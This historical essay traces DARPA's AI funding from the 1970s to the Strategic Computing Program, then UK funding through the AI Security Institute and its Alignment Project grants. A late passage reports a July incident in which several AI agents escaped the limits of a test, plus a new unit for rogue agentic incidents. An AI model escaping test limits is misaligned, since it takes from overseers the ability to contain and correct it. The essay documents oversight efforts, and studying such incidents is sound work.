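The group also had evidence that the approach could work. It had proved several standard theorems about numbers and mathematical groups, and one stating that a circuit for adding binary numbers was correct. It claimed that all except the circuit theorem were far beyond the automatic theorem provers of the day. The formal proofs were still much longer than the ones mathematicians write.

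Taken literally, the fourth question surprisingly favors formal reasoning. A machine that could check any argument would let the armed forces prove that their software worked, and software was one of the problems that Heilmeier most wanted IPTO to solve. The group gave military examples too. A program could compare an analysis of an aerial photograph with a model of a city, or verify that a command system's list of airplanes matched the real ones. But the question concerns only complete success, which was a long way off. Formal reasoning had almost nothing to offer on the test that Licklider reported, which was whether someone in the department would pay for the work now.

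The draft made this weakness more visible by choosing as a major exercise Gödel's proof that the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is consistent with the rest of set theory. The group felt that it owed DARPA an explanation. It believed that representing reasoning posed the same difficulties in widely different subjects, so the choice was mostly "a matter of taste". If so, an official could fairly ask why the group had not chosen logistics instead.

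Most of the project's risk, which the fifth question was meant to expose, comes from the same belief. If everyday reasoning differs from mathematics in ways that matter, success with theorems would be weak evidence of progress toward the larger aim. The chess problems and the plans for a camera reduced this risk somewhat, but the draft does not present them as a way of doing so. The group also did not promise to complete the Gödel proof, because it might learn all it wanted before the end and would then stop. This is a sensible way to do research, but it is of almost no use to a manager checking deliverables.

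The group could state the time and cost of the eighteen months of work, but not of building machines with common sense. Heilmeier's demand for exams was the hardest to meet. The draft includes dated milestones, starting in September 1975, and an examiner could easily verify that FOL had gained a new feature or checked a certain proof. But passing such an exam would not show that the group was getting closer to a program that understands ordinary life.

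McCarthy had set himself a better exam in 1973, the travel problem, and the result was poor. The 1975 draft again includes a journey, from his home to the ARPA office in Washington, among four everyday problems that no single program could even represent. The others were learning a game from its rules, accepting facts about the motives of people who buy and sell used cars, and accepting the most elementary facts of logistics or tactics. Between 1973 and 1975 his group had proved many theorems. An examiner in 1975 could have judged this as progress on the problem or as a retreat to an easier one, and the draft gives reasonable support for either view.

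### DARPA's answer to Stanford

McCarthy received a first reaction, probably from Russell, on August 25. Stanford had asked for considerably more than DARPA had budgeted or had available. Headquarters would not spend so much on formal reasoning because it thought understanding mathematical proofs had "small bearing on tangible Defense problems". "Terry's section", presumably Terry Winograd's work on language understanding, was still not as definite as DARPA had requested. Only the laboratory's reoriented vision work received praise.

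Two days later Russell wrote that final action would have to wait for a budget review with Heilmeier on September 3. By October 7 Earnest expected DARPA's support to continue "at about the present level" for the next eighteen months or so. The exact award is uncertain, but if the level was still near the 1973 request, McCarthy's laboratory would have had about $1.25 million a year, or less after inflation. DARPA continued to fund Stanford but did not grant the increase it had asked for.

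The larger change was in how DARPA classified the work. On October 19 Russell asked Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon for material for an AI program plan with three headings: expert problem solving, natural language and general reasoning. The change affected each part of Stanford's research differently.

| Stanford's research | DARPA's treatment in 1975 |
|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | Refused the amount requested, but kept a place for it in the plan for basic AI through fiscal 1980 |
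| Language understanding | Asked for a more definite proposal and kept it in the same plan |
| Vision | Welcomed the reorientation and moved vision into its Image Understanding program |
| Automatic programming | Moved it into the Software Technology program |
| Feigenbaum's expert programs | Kept them in the basic plan and also bought into HASP, his AI approach to sonar |

So formal reasoning, the work with the weakest military case, survived. Russell seems to have helped. He asked for an overview of FOL that nonspecialists could read, because articles full of jargon would not sell well to management. He wanted accomplishments described at the level of *Scientific American*, with a reason each one mattered. The plan needed only one or two sentences of milestones per period, and he accepted that those for later years would be vague. He also said openly that he had chosen three headings because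 they would be easier to defend than a more accurate division.

Even these modest demands took time and tempted people to exaggerate. In mid-October Earnest told McCarthy that Winograd had nothing significant to report, since his group had spent its effort on foundations for a new system and on writing proposals. The vision and robot arm group's text heavily emphasized remotely piloted vehicles, which interested the military at the time. Earnest doubted that their connection to the group's work was close enough to mention. DARPA's staff had once written such relevance statements in private, but the researchers wrote this one themselves, and a colleague could challenge it before it was sent out.

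Feigenbaum had the least trouble. He called the Heilmeier years rough for anyone defending AI, but remembered little or no cutting of his own budget. His memory may be unreliable, since he dated Heilmeier's term to 1973–75, about two years too early, but his account fits the other evidence. Licklider, during his second term, had told Feigenbaum that his funding request was half of what he needed, and Feigenbaum's DARPA support grew from about $200,000 a year to $400,000 and later $800,000. His programs solved problems that experts recognized, and his sonar work gave him a military customer.

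### MIT and Carnegie Mellon

Licklider also sent the Easter message to Patrick Winston and Michael Dertouzos at MIT and to Allen Newell at Carnegie Mellon. He asked all of them for advice and planned to bring the heads of the AI projects to Washington to meet Heilmeier and the new deputy director. He promised not to make them do research they did not want to do, though IPTO would press them in ways that were "not natural to my philosophy".

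MIT was in a strong position under the new plan. Russell asked it to contribute under all three headings, so its basic work covered the whole range that DARPA still intended to support. It could also point to MACSYMA, one of the few AI programs with users in government laboratories. Much less is on record about how MIT's researchers reacted. Heilmeier did not say which universities had felt entitled to DARPA's money, but he blamed only some of them and said that other academics respected his point of view.

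Carnegie Mellon was more exposed. Russell listed it only under expert problem solving, and its largest applied effort was the speech program that DARPA ended in 1976. Newell remembered Heilmeier's attempts to cut back AI and speech research, but Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research said that Heilmeier had wanted to eliminate AI. Telepolis quotes Denicoff as saying that Heilmeier was "absolutely not sold" on AI and asked JASON, a group of university scientists who advise the Pentagon, to examine the field. According to Denicoff, Heilmeier gave up his aim after a "bloody" political fight and settled for "one pound of flesh", the speech program.

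The messages of 1975 support only part of this. In April Heilmeier listed speech understanding among the important things IPTO could do, if the military had a clear use for it. Licklider called this a major reversal after earlier coolness. Heilmeier also promised to hold the overall AI budget steady, which he probably would not have done if he meant to abolish the field, though the resistance may already have changed his mind. Licklider remembered him as "initially dead against AI" but added that this might have been his own wrong perception. He regretted not explaining AI more patiently to Heilmeier, a physicist who wanted to understand it as he understood liquid crystals.

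### What accountability could measure

In the DARPA interview, Heilmeier described the settlement as a bargain in which the laboratories would work on near-term problems that he considered important and the agency would continue to fund basic research. He said that university groups had been "reasonably successful" with Morse code and sonar, but he offered no measurements and was judging his own policy after thirty years. Licklider's message confirms the outline of the bargain, including Feigenbaum's part in the sonar work. It also shows that the applied work had to be funded from the existing budget, which left less money for other work. Heilmeier did not mention this condition.

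Heilmeier had a good case for his demands. DARPA had funded the research for more than a decade with little checking, and its own computing office admitted that hardly anyone in the Pentagon could name a benefit. Licklider accepted most of this criticism when he proposed building an applications wing. But he thought that important applications would follow from new methods, and he wanted the agency to help move them into use, whereas Heilmeier wanted the application first and asked what DARPA could do with the technology "now, not 20 years from now".

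One of Heilmeier's own silver bullets, adaptive command and control, failed that test during his term. It was supposed to let a commander ask a computer a question and quickly get an answer, or at least related information, when the Pacific Fleet's staff might need a week. Heilmeier said that at the time "we didn't have the foggiest idea of how to produce it", and that search engines achieved something like it twenty years later. He was still glad to have started it because people came to recognize that the approach was important, an argument Licklider could have made for most of the AI program.

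The stealth airplane, Heilmeier's proudest achievement, fit his questions much better. Its designers had the clear principle of accepting poor aerodynamics in exchange for a small radar signature. They took the flight control system from an existing fighter and aimed to fly within two years, so they could identify the risks and set a test of success. Heilmeier recognized the difference himself. Asked about regrets, he said he had perhaps spent too little time on computer science, where "there were inventions that had to be made" and the work took longer.

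Earnest's remark that nobody can schedule discoveries applies to that second kind of work. Heilmeier had lived through an example at RCA, where his group found the effects behind the liquid crystal display partly by accident. When he told the television pioneer Vladimir Zworykin that they had stumbled on them, Zworykin replied that "to stumble you have to be moving". Heilmeier took this as support for directed research, since his group had known from the start that it needed a flat, low-voltage display. A goal can help researchers decide where to look, and Stanford's vision group probably lost little by working toward one. But RCA could not have used its goal to predict when the discovery would come, so Earnest's objection still applied to the catechism's question about how long the work would take.

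## How much exploratory AI work was lost, and what caused it

Stanford's AI laboratory kept roughly the same funding through 1975 but faced more conditions on how to use it. The effect on the field as a whole is harder to determine, because people who describe a collapse in the 1970s can mean that ARPA spent less on AI in total, gave less to each leading laboratory, or left researchers less room to work without naming an application.

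### What ARPA spent

No continuous series of ARPA's AI spending runs from 1968 to 1980. Before 1969 much of the money was part of larger contracts such as Project MAC. *The Advanced Research Projects Agency, 1958-1974*, a history on the Black Vault website, mostly stops in 1972 and never goes past 1974. The best evidence for the years before fiscal 1976 is a few contracts and two rough totals. In spring 1975 IPTO planners put ARPA's investment in AI at more than $35 million in ten years, while Licklider wrote of more than $50 million over a slightly longer period. These totals average roughly $3.5 million to $5 million a year. The planners also guessed, with a question mark, that ARPA supplied 75 percent of the field's support.

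Yearly figures are available from fiscal 1976, which began in July 1975. DARPA gave Congress the following amounts in its statement on the fiscal 1978 budget. Only the 1976 column shows actual spending.

| Millions of dollars | 1976 (actual) | 1977 (estimate) | 1978 (request) | 1979 (projection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Systems, the main AI line | 8.0 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| Image Understanding | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
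| Speech Processing | 5.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| These three lines together | 17.1 | 15.3 | 14.8 | 14.0 |
| The three lines in 1977 prices | 18.0 | 15.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| All of DARPA in 1977 prices | 226 | 235 | 266 | 290 |

The rows in 1977 prices use an inflation rate of about 5.5 percent a year, based on DARPA's claim that a 19 percent larger budget in fiscal 1978 would buy 13 percent more work.

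On these figures, the three AI lines would have lost about 30 percent of their purchasing power in three years, while the agency's whole budget grew by 28 percent. Prices actually rose faster than 5.5 percent a year in 1978 and 1979, so the real decline would have been larger if DARPA had kept to the plan. But the 1979 column was a projection made well in advance, and DARPA had a different director by the time that year began.

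The drop in 1977 came entirely from speech funding, which fell by $2.8 million. That is close to the $3 million a year that Roberts had committed to Speech Understanding Research, which the same statement lists among DARPA's terminated programs. Funding for Intelligent Systems rose by 13 percent that year, or 7 to 8 percent after inflation. In fiscal 1976 it was already above the previous decade's average, as estimated from the two rough totals, probably even after inflation. So funding for the main AI line had not collapsed by 1977, in the middle of what popular histories call the first AI winter.

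The AI budget lines do not match AI research exactly. Intelligent Systems included a new program on computer terminals, and Image Understanding and Speech Processing also covered compressing pictures and speech for transmission. DARPA also funded some AI work outside these lines. It had moved Stanford's automatic programming to its Software Technology line, and it paid for some AI work on sonar through its tactical office. This outside funding makes a decline in the AI lines look somewhat larger than the decline in AI research.

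The statement also gives an idea of what replaced AI, which was losing its place to other computing research more than to weapons. DARPA planned to increase its basic research on computers and communications from $15.6 million in 1976 to $22.3 million in 1979. A new line for advanced networks would grow from nothing to $5.4 million, and another for advanced digital structures from $4.3 million to $6.8 million. Much of this work was exploratory too.

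### What the leading laboratories received

The National Research Council judged that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much" after Roberts took over, although reporting demands grew. This is the strongest published statement that funding did not collapse, but it does not rest on budget records. The Council said its chapter relied mainly on published accounts and interviews and drew little from funding agencies' files.

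The available evidence on individual contracts mostly agrees with the Council's account. McCarthy's laboratory asked for $1.25 million a year in 1973 and expected about the same level of support to continue in late 1975. But consumer prices rose by about a fifth between those years, so a level budget would have bought about a sixth less, and a laboratory director would have felt that as a cut.

The average also doesn't show that some labs gained funding while others lost it. Feigenbaum's support at Stanford grew fourfold over several years, while SRI lost its robot and Carnegie Mellon lost the speech program. Carnegie Mellon is the clearest case of a large loss of funding, because Roberts had planned to spend another $15 million on a second phase, some of it presumably there. The lack of figures for MIT is a serious gap because it was probably one of the two largest recipients.

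### How much work needed no stated application

The official budget categories are little help in measuring how much exploratory AI work was lost, because the research changed within a single category. DARPA paid for Intelligent Systems from its budget for basic research, category 6.1, both before and after Heilmeier told Licklider at the end of March 1975 that most AI work should test military uses.

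As a rough upper estimate, the order covered over $4 million of the $8 million that DARPA spent on Intelligent Systems in fiscal 1976, if "most" means more than half. The work that researchers gave up was probably worth less, because DARPA kept a plan for basic AI through fiscal 1980 and SRI's work on a repair assistant still addressed many of the robot project's questions.

Other losses do not appear in any account. Winograd's group at Stanford spent part of 1975 writing proposals instead of doing research. Researchers may also have stopped proposing subjects they expected DARPA to refuse, and those unwritten proposals cannot be counted.

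DARPA also divided its fiscal 1978 program by maturity, with 18.8 percent for "seed" efforts in new areas, 61.2 percent for promising "saplings" and 20 percent for mature "trees". It asked for more basic research money mainly to pursue geophysics and new methods of detection. Intelligent Systems would fall from 24 percent of the basic research budget in 1976 to 13 percent in 1979. That planned drop is the best available sign that the agency's leaders cared less about open-ended AI, though it doesn't show how much freedom any research group had.

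### Whether there was an AI winter in the 1970s

Thomas Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the story of a first AI winter from 1974 to 1980 comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history. He tested that story by asking whether the community of AI researchers shrank.

His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978, and by the end of that period one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

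Haigh also counted how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in a large collection of English texts. Its use stalled in the mid-1960s, supposedly the field's golden age, and then rose steadily through the 1970s. As other signs of growth, he mentions that almost 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977 and that American researchers founded their own national association in 1979.

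These numbers are strong evidence against a general decline of interest, but they do not measure funding. Anyone could join SIGART, including students and programmers who did no AI research. Authors could also use the phrase more often because they were criticizing the field, as several did in those years. The growth in membership may have made funding feel tighter. If DARPA's spending on AI was about level from 1973 to 1978, spending per SIGART member fell by about two-thirds, before adjusting for inflation.

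Haigh recognizes part of this problem, conceding that any slowdown at DARPA would have hit the elite laboratories hardest and that their researchers were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. His argument explains how a funding squeeze at a few laboratories could be remembered as an AI winter across the field. The National Research Council lists a second tier of universities that DARPA also supported, including Massachusetts, Maryland, Rutgers and Texas, and researchers there never had as much freedom to lose.

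Historians disagree about how to describe the period. Roland and Shiman (2002) titled a section of the opening chapter of *Strategic Computing*, their history of DARPA's large computing program of the 1980s, "AI Autumn". Skinner writes of a crisis in research funding but also calls the same years an "immensely fruitful time period". Both descriptions could be true, since ideas that researchers had developed with earlier funding were still producing results.

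The term "winter" describes the 1970s better for some AI groups, especially those working on robots and speech, than for the field as a whole, where neither money nor interest collapsed.

### Section 203

Section 203 does not appear to have caused the loss. If it had, ARPA would have ended or reduced AI contracts while the strict law was in force, from November 1969 to October 1970, or soon afterwards. Instead, ARPA rejected none of its projects, kept funding Shakey into 1972 and began the speech program in 1971. The speech program alone added more to AI spending each year than Stanford's laboratory received.

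The law could also have had a delayed effect, because the relevance statements it introduced gave later directors the habit and vocabulary of discussing research in terms of military relevance. But Lukasik and Heilmeier asked for milestones, military buyers and early results, none of which the law required, and they could have asked for these without it.

The amendment probably had a larger effect outside ARPA. According to the National Research Council, some of the military's support for basic research declined swiftly, and the Pentagon transferred several basic computer science programs to NSF as a result. The Navy and Air Force had once paid for small AI projects, and their reviewers applied the law more strictly than ARPA did. If those offices became more cautious about AI, the law may have left the field more dependent on ARPA, which would have been nearly the opposite of what Mansfield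 wanted.

### The military turn at ARPA and its directors

ARPA's own turn toward military work fits the dates better, because the agency's leaders reviewed every project for its military value in 1967 and 1968, before Congress acted. Alan Blue, an administrator at IPTO, recalled that the office's objective changed while he worked there and that "the political and budget climate changed." Telepolis, which quotes him, attributes the new emphasis to both changes inside the Defense Department and pressure from Congress.

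A shrinking budget gave the directors a reason to be selective. ARPA spent about $250 million a year in the early 1960s and $214 million in fiscal 1976, by which time prices had nearly doubled, so its purchasing power had fallen by more than half. Computing did better than the rest of the agency. IPTO's budget grew from $9 million in fiscal 1963 to at least $27 million in fiscal 1976, but the office still had to defend itself as the agency shrank. Skinner thinks that defeat in Vietnam led people to question defense spending in general, which in turn reduced funding for AI.

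This political climate is hard to separate from Section 203 because both grew out of the Vietnam War. ARPA's directors and the law's supporters in Congress were reacting to similar doubts about the purpose of military research. Those doubts remained after Congress softened the law in 1970, and repealing it would not have removed them either.

Individual directors mattered because they had to approve the projects. Lukasik protected AI as a long-term investment and also insisted on milestones, so a change of director alone does not explain the new paperwork. Heilmeier dates his term from late 1974 to the end of 1977, which overlaps with the first half of the supposed AI winter. Licklider recorded the instructions to redirect AI research within a day or two of receiving them, which is direct evidence of how Heilmeier influenced the research.

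It is less clear whether Heilmeier was responsible for a loss of money. He had promised to keep the total steady, and the Intelligent Systems budget grew in the one full fiscal year for which both a before and an after figure exist. The decline appears in the plans for 1978 and 1979, which he prepared, but he left before most of that money was due to be paid out. Skinner's account of him is kinder than that of many researchers. She says he mediated between Pentagon leaders and researchers and fought to keep the field both research-oriented and capable of applications. The evidence from 1975 supports her on the continued budget, although the laboratories gave up much of their freedom to get it.

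### Disappointing results

AI researchers had made promises they could not keep. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within much less than 25 years machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations". Haigh recounts that by the mid-1970s, theorists had found that every known method for solving many central AI problems, including planning and game playing, can take impossibly long as the problem grows. Progress would therefore have to come from methods that worked in some cases and failed in others.

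DARPA did not consistently cut the projects that performed worst, as it should have if poor results had driven its decisions. It ended SRI's Shakey project soon after the robot had improved a great deal, and it ended the speech program although Harpy had a strong claim to have met the program's target. It kept Stanford's formal reasoning work in the basic research plan although that work was still far from its main goal. The best evidence that results drove funding is the case of Feigenbaum, whose programs matched human experts in narrow fields and who received more money.

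The Pentagon was disappointed more by AI's lack of usefulness than by its lack of scientific progress. IPTO's planners noted in 1975 that an official in the Pentagon's research directorate doubted whether AI had helped solve defense problems. Researchers could not answer this doubt by showing that their programs had improved. Broken promises made AI's usefulness easier to question, and they probably explain why several people who knew little about AI felt confident questioning it.

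### The Lighthill report and the American Study Group

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge who had no background in the field. Haigh says the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important British center. Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models that helped scientists study the brain, but he opposed trying to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. He was especially critical of robotics and attributed AI's successes to older disciplines.

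According to the National Research Council, the Lighthill report prompted the Defense Department to set up a panel to assess DARPA's AI program. The panel, known as the American Study Group, included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions as the report. Heilmeier received its findings while he was still assistant director of defense research. The Council, following the sociologist James Fleck, says the two reviews moved DARPA's money out of robotics and toward "mission-oriented direct research". Saul Amarel, an AI researcher at Rutgers, disagreed, saying of the Lighthill report that "it didn't affect this country".

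The dates count against part of Fleck's account. DARPA had already declined to continue Shakey in 1972, so a report from 1973 cannot have caused the field's best-known loss in robotics. Lukasik had questioned the value of AI even earlier. The reviews could have influenced later decisions, and Heilmeier's 1975 instructions do resemble the direction Fleck describes. But Heilmeier had also heard complaints from Pentagon offices for years, and according to Licklider, they were the main reason for the change.

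*Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Defense*, a Stanford draft from the end of August 1973, reviews a decade of progress and discusses possible military applications. It may have come out of the panel's work, but only its timing and subject connect it to the panel, and McCarthy's group had other reasons to write such a paper. The most likely effect of the two reviews was to give skeptics in the Pentagon some respectable support for what they already believed.

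Lighthill's influence was more direct in Britain, where the council that sponsored his report controlled the funding. Even so, the council later paid for a new planning program at Edinburgh in 1975 and 1976. Haigh considers it unclear how, or whether, an attack on one controversial laboratory led to an international collapse.

### What NSF took over

A DARPA cut was a loss to the field only if nobody else paid for the work. Mansfield had hoped NSF would take over funding for general science, and Heilmeier wanted it to do the same for basic AI. IPTO's planners hoped the White House budget office would help arrange the transfer.

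NSF took over some of the Pentagon's basic computer science programs after 1969, and Haigh describes responsibility for basic research moving increasingly toward it. But federal spending in 1984, nine years after Heilmeier's instructions, suggests that any transfer of AI research was limited. All federal agencies outside the Defense Department, including NSF, the National Institutes of Health and NASA, together paid for only $12 million (27 percent) of the government's $44.1 million in basic AI research that year. DARPA alone still paid for almost half.

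NSF's small role in funding AI cannot have started the pressure on the field, but it made the pressure much more effective, because researchers who disliked DARPA's terms in 1975 still had few other sources of funding, especially if they built robots.

### More money and a smaller basic share, 1984–1988

The National Research Council points out that the shift toward applications eventually brought more money. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence and faster computers. The Council's figures for all federal AI research in the following years list this program separately.

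| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 31.0 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 73.0 |
| Strategic Computing, all counted as applied | 49.0 | 63.0 | 116.0 | 92.0 | 115.0 |
| Total | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252.0 | 257.0 | 274.0 |
| Basic research as a share of the total | 42% | 40% | 32% | 33% | 31% |

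Total funding grew by a factor of 2.6 in four years. Basic research nearly doubled, a rise of about 70 percent after inflation, but its share fell from 42 to 31 percent. Strategic Computing was only part of the reason. Excluding it, the basic share still fell from 78 to 54 percent because other applied research grew almost sixfold. The exact shares are uncertain because, as the Council warns, such categories are somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence. DARPA budgeted all of Strategic Computing as applied, although the program's goals required fundamental advances.

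DARPA's spending on basic AI research roughly doubled from $21.6 million in 1984 to $44 million in 1987, then fell to $36 million in 1988. Its spending on applied AI research rose from $135.5 million to $151 million between 1987 and 1988. Adjusted for inflation, the 1984 figure for basic research was about equal to fiscal 1976 spending on the Intelligent Systems and Image Understanding lines. If the categories are comparable, DARPA's basic AI research may not have grown in real terms over those eight years.

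The way DARPA sold the program explains much of the imbalance. The Good Science Project, which studies research funding, describes a disagreement over Strategic Computing between Robert Kahn, the head of IPTO, and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director. Kahn wanted to build up computing technology broadly and thought it nearly pointless to predict specific uses. Cooper believed that Congress would not pay for a "technology base" without knowing what it would do for a commander in the field, so he built the proposal around an assistant for fighter pilots, a battle management system for the Navy and a self-driving vehicle for the Army.

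Cooper got the funding, and Kahn kept some of the independence he wanted. Managers of the underlying research on speech, software and computer design did not answer to the managers of the three applications and could choose their own projects, but the applications influenced their goals. DARPA asked for speech systems that could recognize a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place, partly because a commander or a pilot would need them.

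About 60 percent of Strategic Computing's funds went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defense companies. DARPA gave Lockheed $13.2 million and McDonnell $8.8 million to develop the pilot's assistant, and each agreed to pay half the development costs. In March 1988 Lockheed's system handled a stuck fuel valve and planned a new mission in a simulated cockpit, but it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing. The Air Force wanted the assistant in aircraft within three years, but it never reached them.

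## UK government funding: the AI Security Institute and ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

DARPA won more money for AI in the 1980s by tying it to military applications. The British government now funds AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and unlikely to cause serious harm, and increasingly justifies it on security grounds. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced AI models and awards research grants. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), modeled on ARPA, runs a program called Safeguarded AI. This section examines what each funder requires a project to show, who decides, how long the money lasts and what the funder has dropped.

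### From AI Safety to AI Security

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. He wanted it to focus on serious risks with security implications. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on the risks of the most advanced models. It also narrowed its scope and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

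Kyle made the change without legislation. He reported it to Parliament ten days later in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), and explained it the same day in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. In the letter, Kyle (2025) argued that the public expected such an institute to concentrate on security, and that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly improved over the previous 18 months. Other parts of his department would handle bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition, and work on AI assurance (checking that AI systems are fit to use). He gave no budget for either, so it is unclear whether research on bias gained or lost money overall.

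The letter also kept alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, in the institute's remit. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Alignment research could therefore count as security research.

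### The dispute over the security framing

Some experts worried that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", the Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. One of them was Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. Their concern is reasonable, because AI can do harm without an attacker or a weapon. For example, a hiring program that rates one group of applicants unfairly low harms them even if everyone uses it as intended.

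The timing also suggested a political motive. A few days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, US Vice President J. D. Vance had argued against being too risk-averse about AI, and Fortune (2025) wrote that Kyle "struck a very similar note". The government announced the new name together with an agreement with the AI company Anthropic to explore uses of its models in public services. The government was therefore becoming a partner of a company whose models its own institute tests.

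Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that its focus "from the start has been on security", and Kyle promised that its work "won't change". Both had an interest in stressing continuity. Their claims fit the decision to exclude bias only if bias had been a small part of the institute's work, and its research since then is some evidence that it was.

### What the institute studies now

The institute published a research agenda on May 6, 2025, according to *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by the technology trade association techUK. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* lists its areas of risk research, which include criminal and cyber misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence, meaning AI's ability to sway what people think. A narrow definition of national security could easily exclude human influence,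 but the institute continued to work on it. In June 2026 the institute (UK AISI) released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask them, in speech and text and in five languages.

The institute's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, is the best evidence of how broad its work was before it was renamed. It announced the scheme at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, it chose 20 projects, with up to £200,000 each, to study how society could withstand AI failures in areas such as finance, healthcare and transport. It then closed the scheme to applications. Part of the subject moved to the Challenge Fund, which the institute opened three weeks after Kyle's speech. UK AISI's *Grants* justifies this fund on the grounds that failures or misuse of AI in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids could cause "systemic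 disruptions and security risks". Researchers could therefore still study much the same problem, though its description now included security.

Apart from bias and freedom of speech, no line of work visibly ended because of the new name. Outsiders cannot fully check this because UK AISI considers its work too sensitive to publish all its methods and objectives.

Alignment research has done well at the institute. Its alignment team described its plans in a post the day after the agenda came out. The team says it is concerned with AI systems that pursue a harmful course of action on their own, outside human control. It starts from a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. Where the argument has a gap, the team tries to turn it into a well-defined problem in an existing field, so that a mathematician can work on it without knowing much about AI safety.

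This method also makes relevance easier to explain. Donald MacArthur of the Pentagon needed three steps to connect a project with a military function. Connecting alignment as a whole with security takes only one, because an AI system outside human control is itself a security threat. Connecting an individual theorem may take several steps, but the safety case records them.

### Money and staff

The UK government gave the AI Security Institute £240 million in 2025, and the institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to *AI oversight*, a September 2026 column in Mint. At that rate, the 2025 money would last about three and a half years. The column calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI and puts its American counterpart's budget at $10 million a year.

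HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October 2026 for testing, research and technical standards, almost two more years of spending at the current rate. The money was part of a larger AI package in that autumn's budget, which techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts at more than £700 million. Over £415 million of the package was for security, including £165 million for protection against biological threats. The shift toward security has therefore not left the institute short of money. It may have made funding easier to win, but this is unproven because the abilities of AI systems, and public worry about them, also grew between 2025 and 2026.

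AI systems acting on their own have also become a concern for security agencies. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the AI minister, raised a July incident in which several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents".

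UK AISI employed more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026, and its leaders came from both government and research. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Officials without research experience are therefore unlikely to decide alone which technical questions matter.

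### Grants for alignment research

The institute's largest grant scheme is the Alignment Project, which it launched on July 30, 2025, with £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies. In its launch announcement, the UK government also gave an economic reason for the project, arguing that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to adopting AI, lack of trust.

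By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other partners included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the charity Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7 percent of applicants. Grants averaged about £450,000 and ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

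Many of the projects are exploratory. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI systems, studying among other things whether designers could influence a system's behavior by choosing what it remembers and forgets. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the procedure that adjusts an AI model during training. Current procedures can reach many different solutions, and nobody can predict well which one. With the Stanford method, the result should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training toward safer models. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

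### What an applicant must show

The relevance test for these grants is broad. Under UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a project must help prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they attempt them, or help design systems that do not attempt such actions. The suggested topics range from pure theory to experiments, and applicants may propose others. In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the alignment team says it chose areas it thinks the field underrates.

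Theoretical work can pass this test much more easily than topology could pass the one the US Army applied in 1970, because the institute's mission is itself a research problem that mathematicians can address directly.

The other tests are harder for exploratory work to meet. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, reviewers also judge whether a proposal is feasible, innovative and "actionable", and whether the team is likely to deliver. A feasible proposal needs clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes, while an actionable one needs "clear, tangible outputs" and a plan for getting the findings to people who can use them. The opening application allows up to 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, and another 500 for deliverables (results promised in advance) and their dates.

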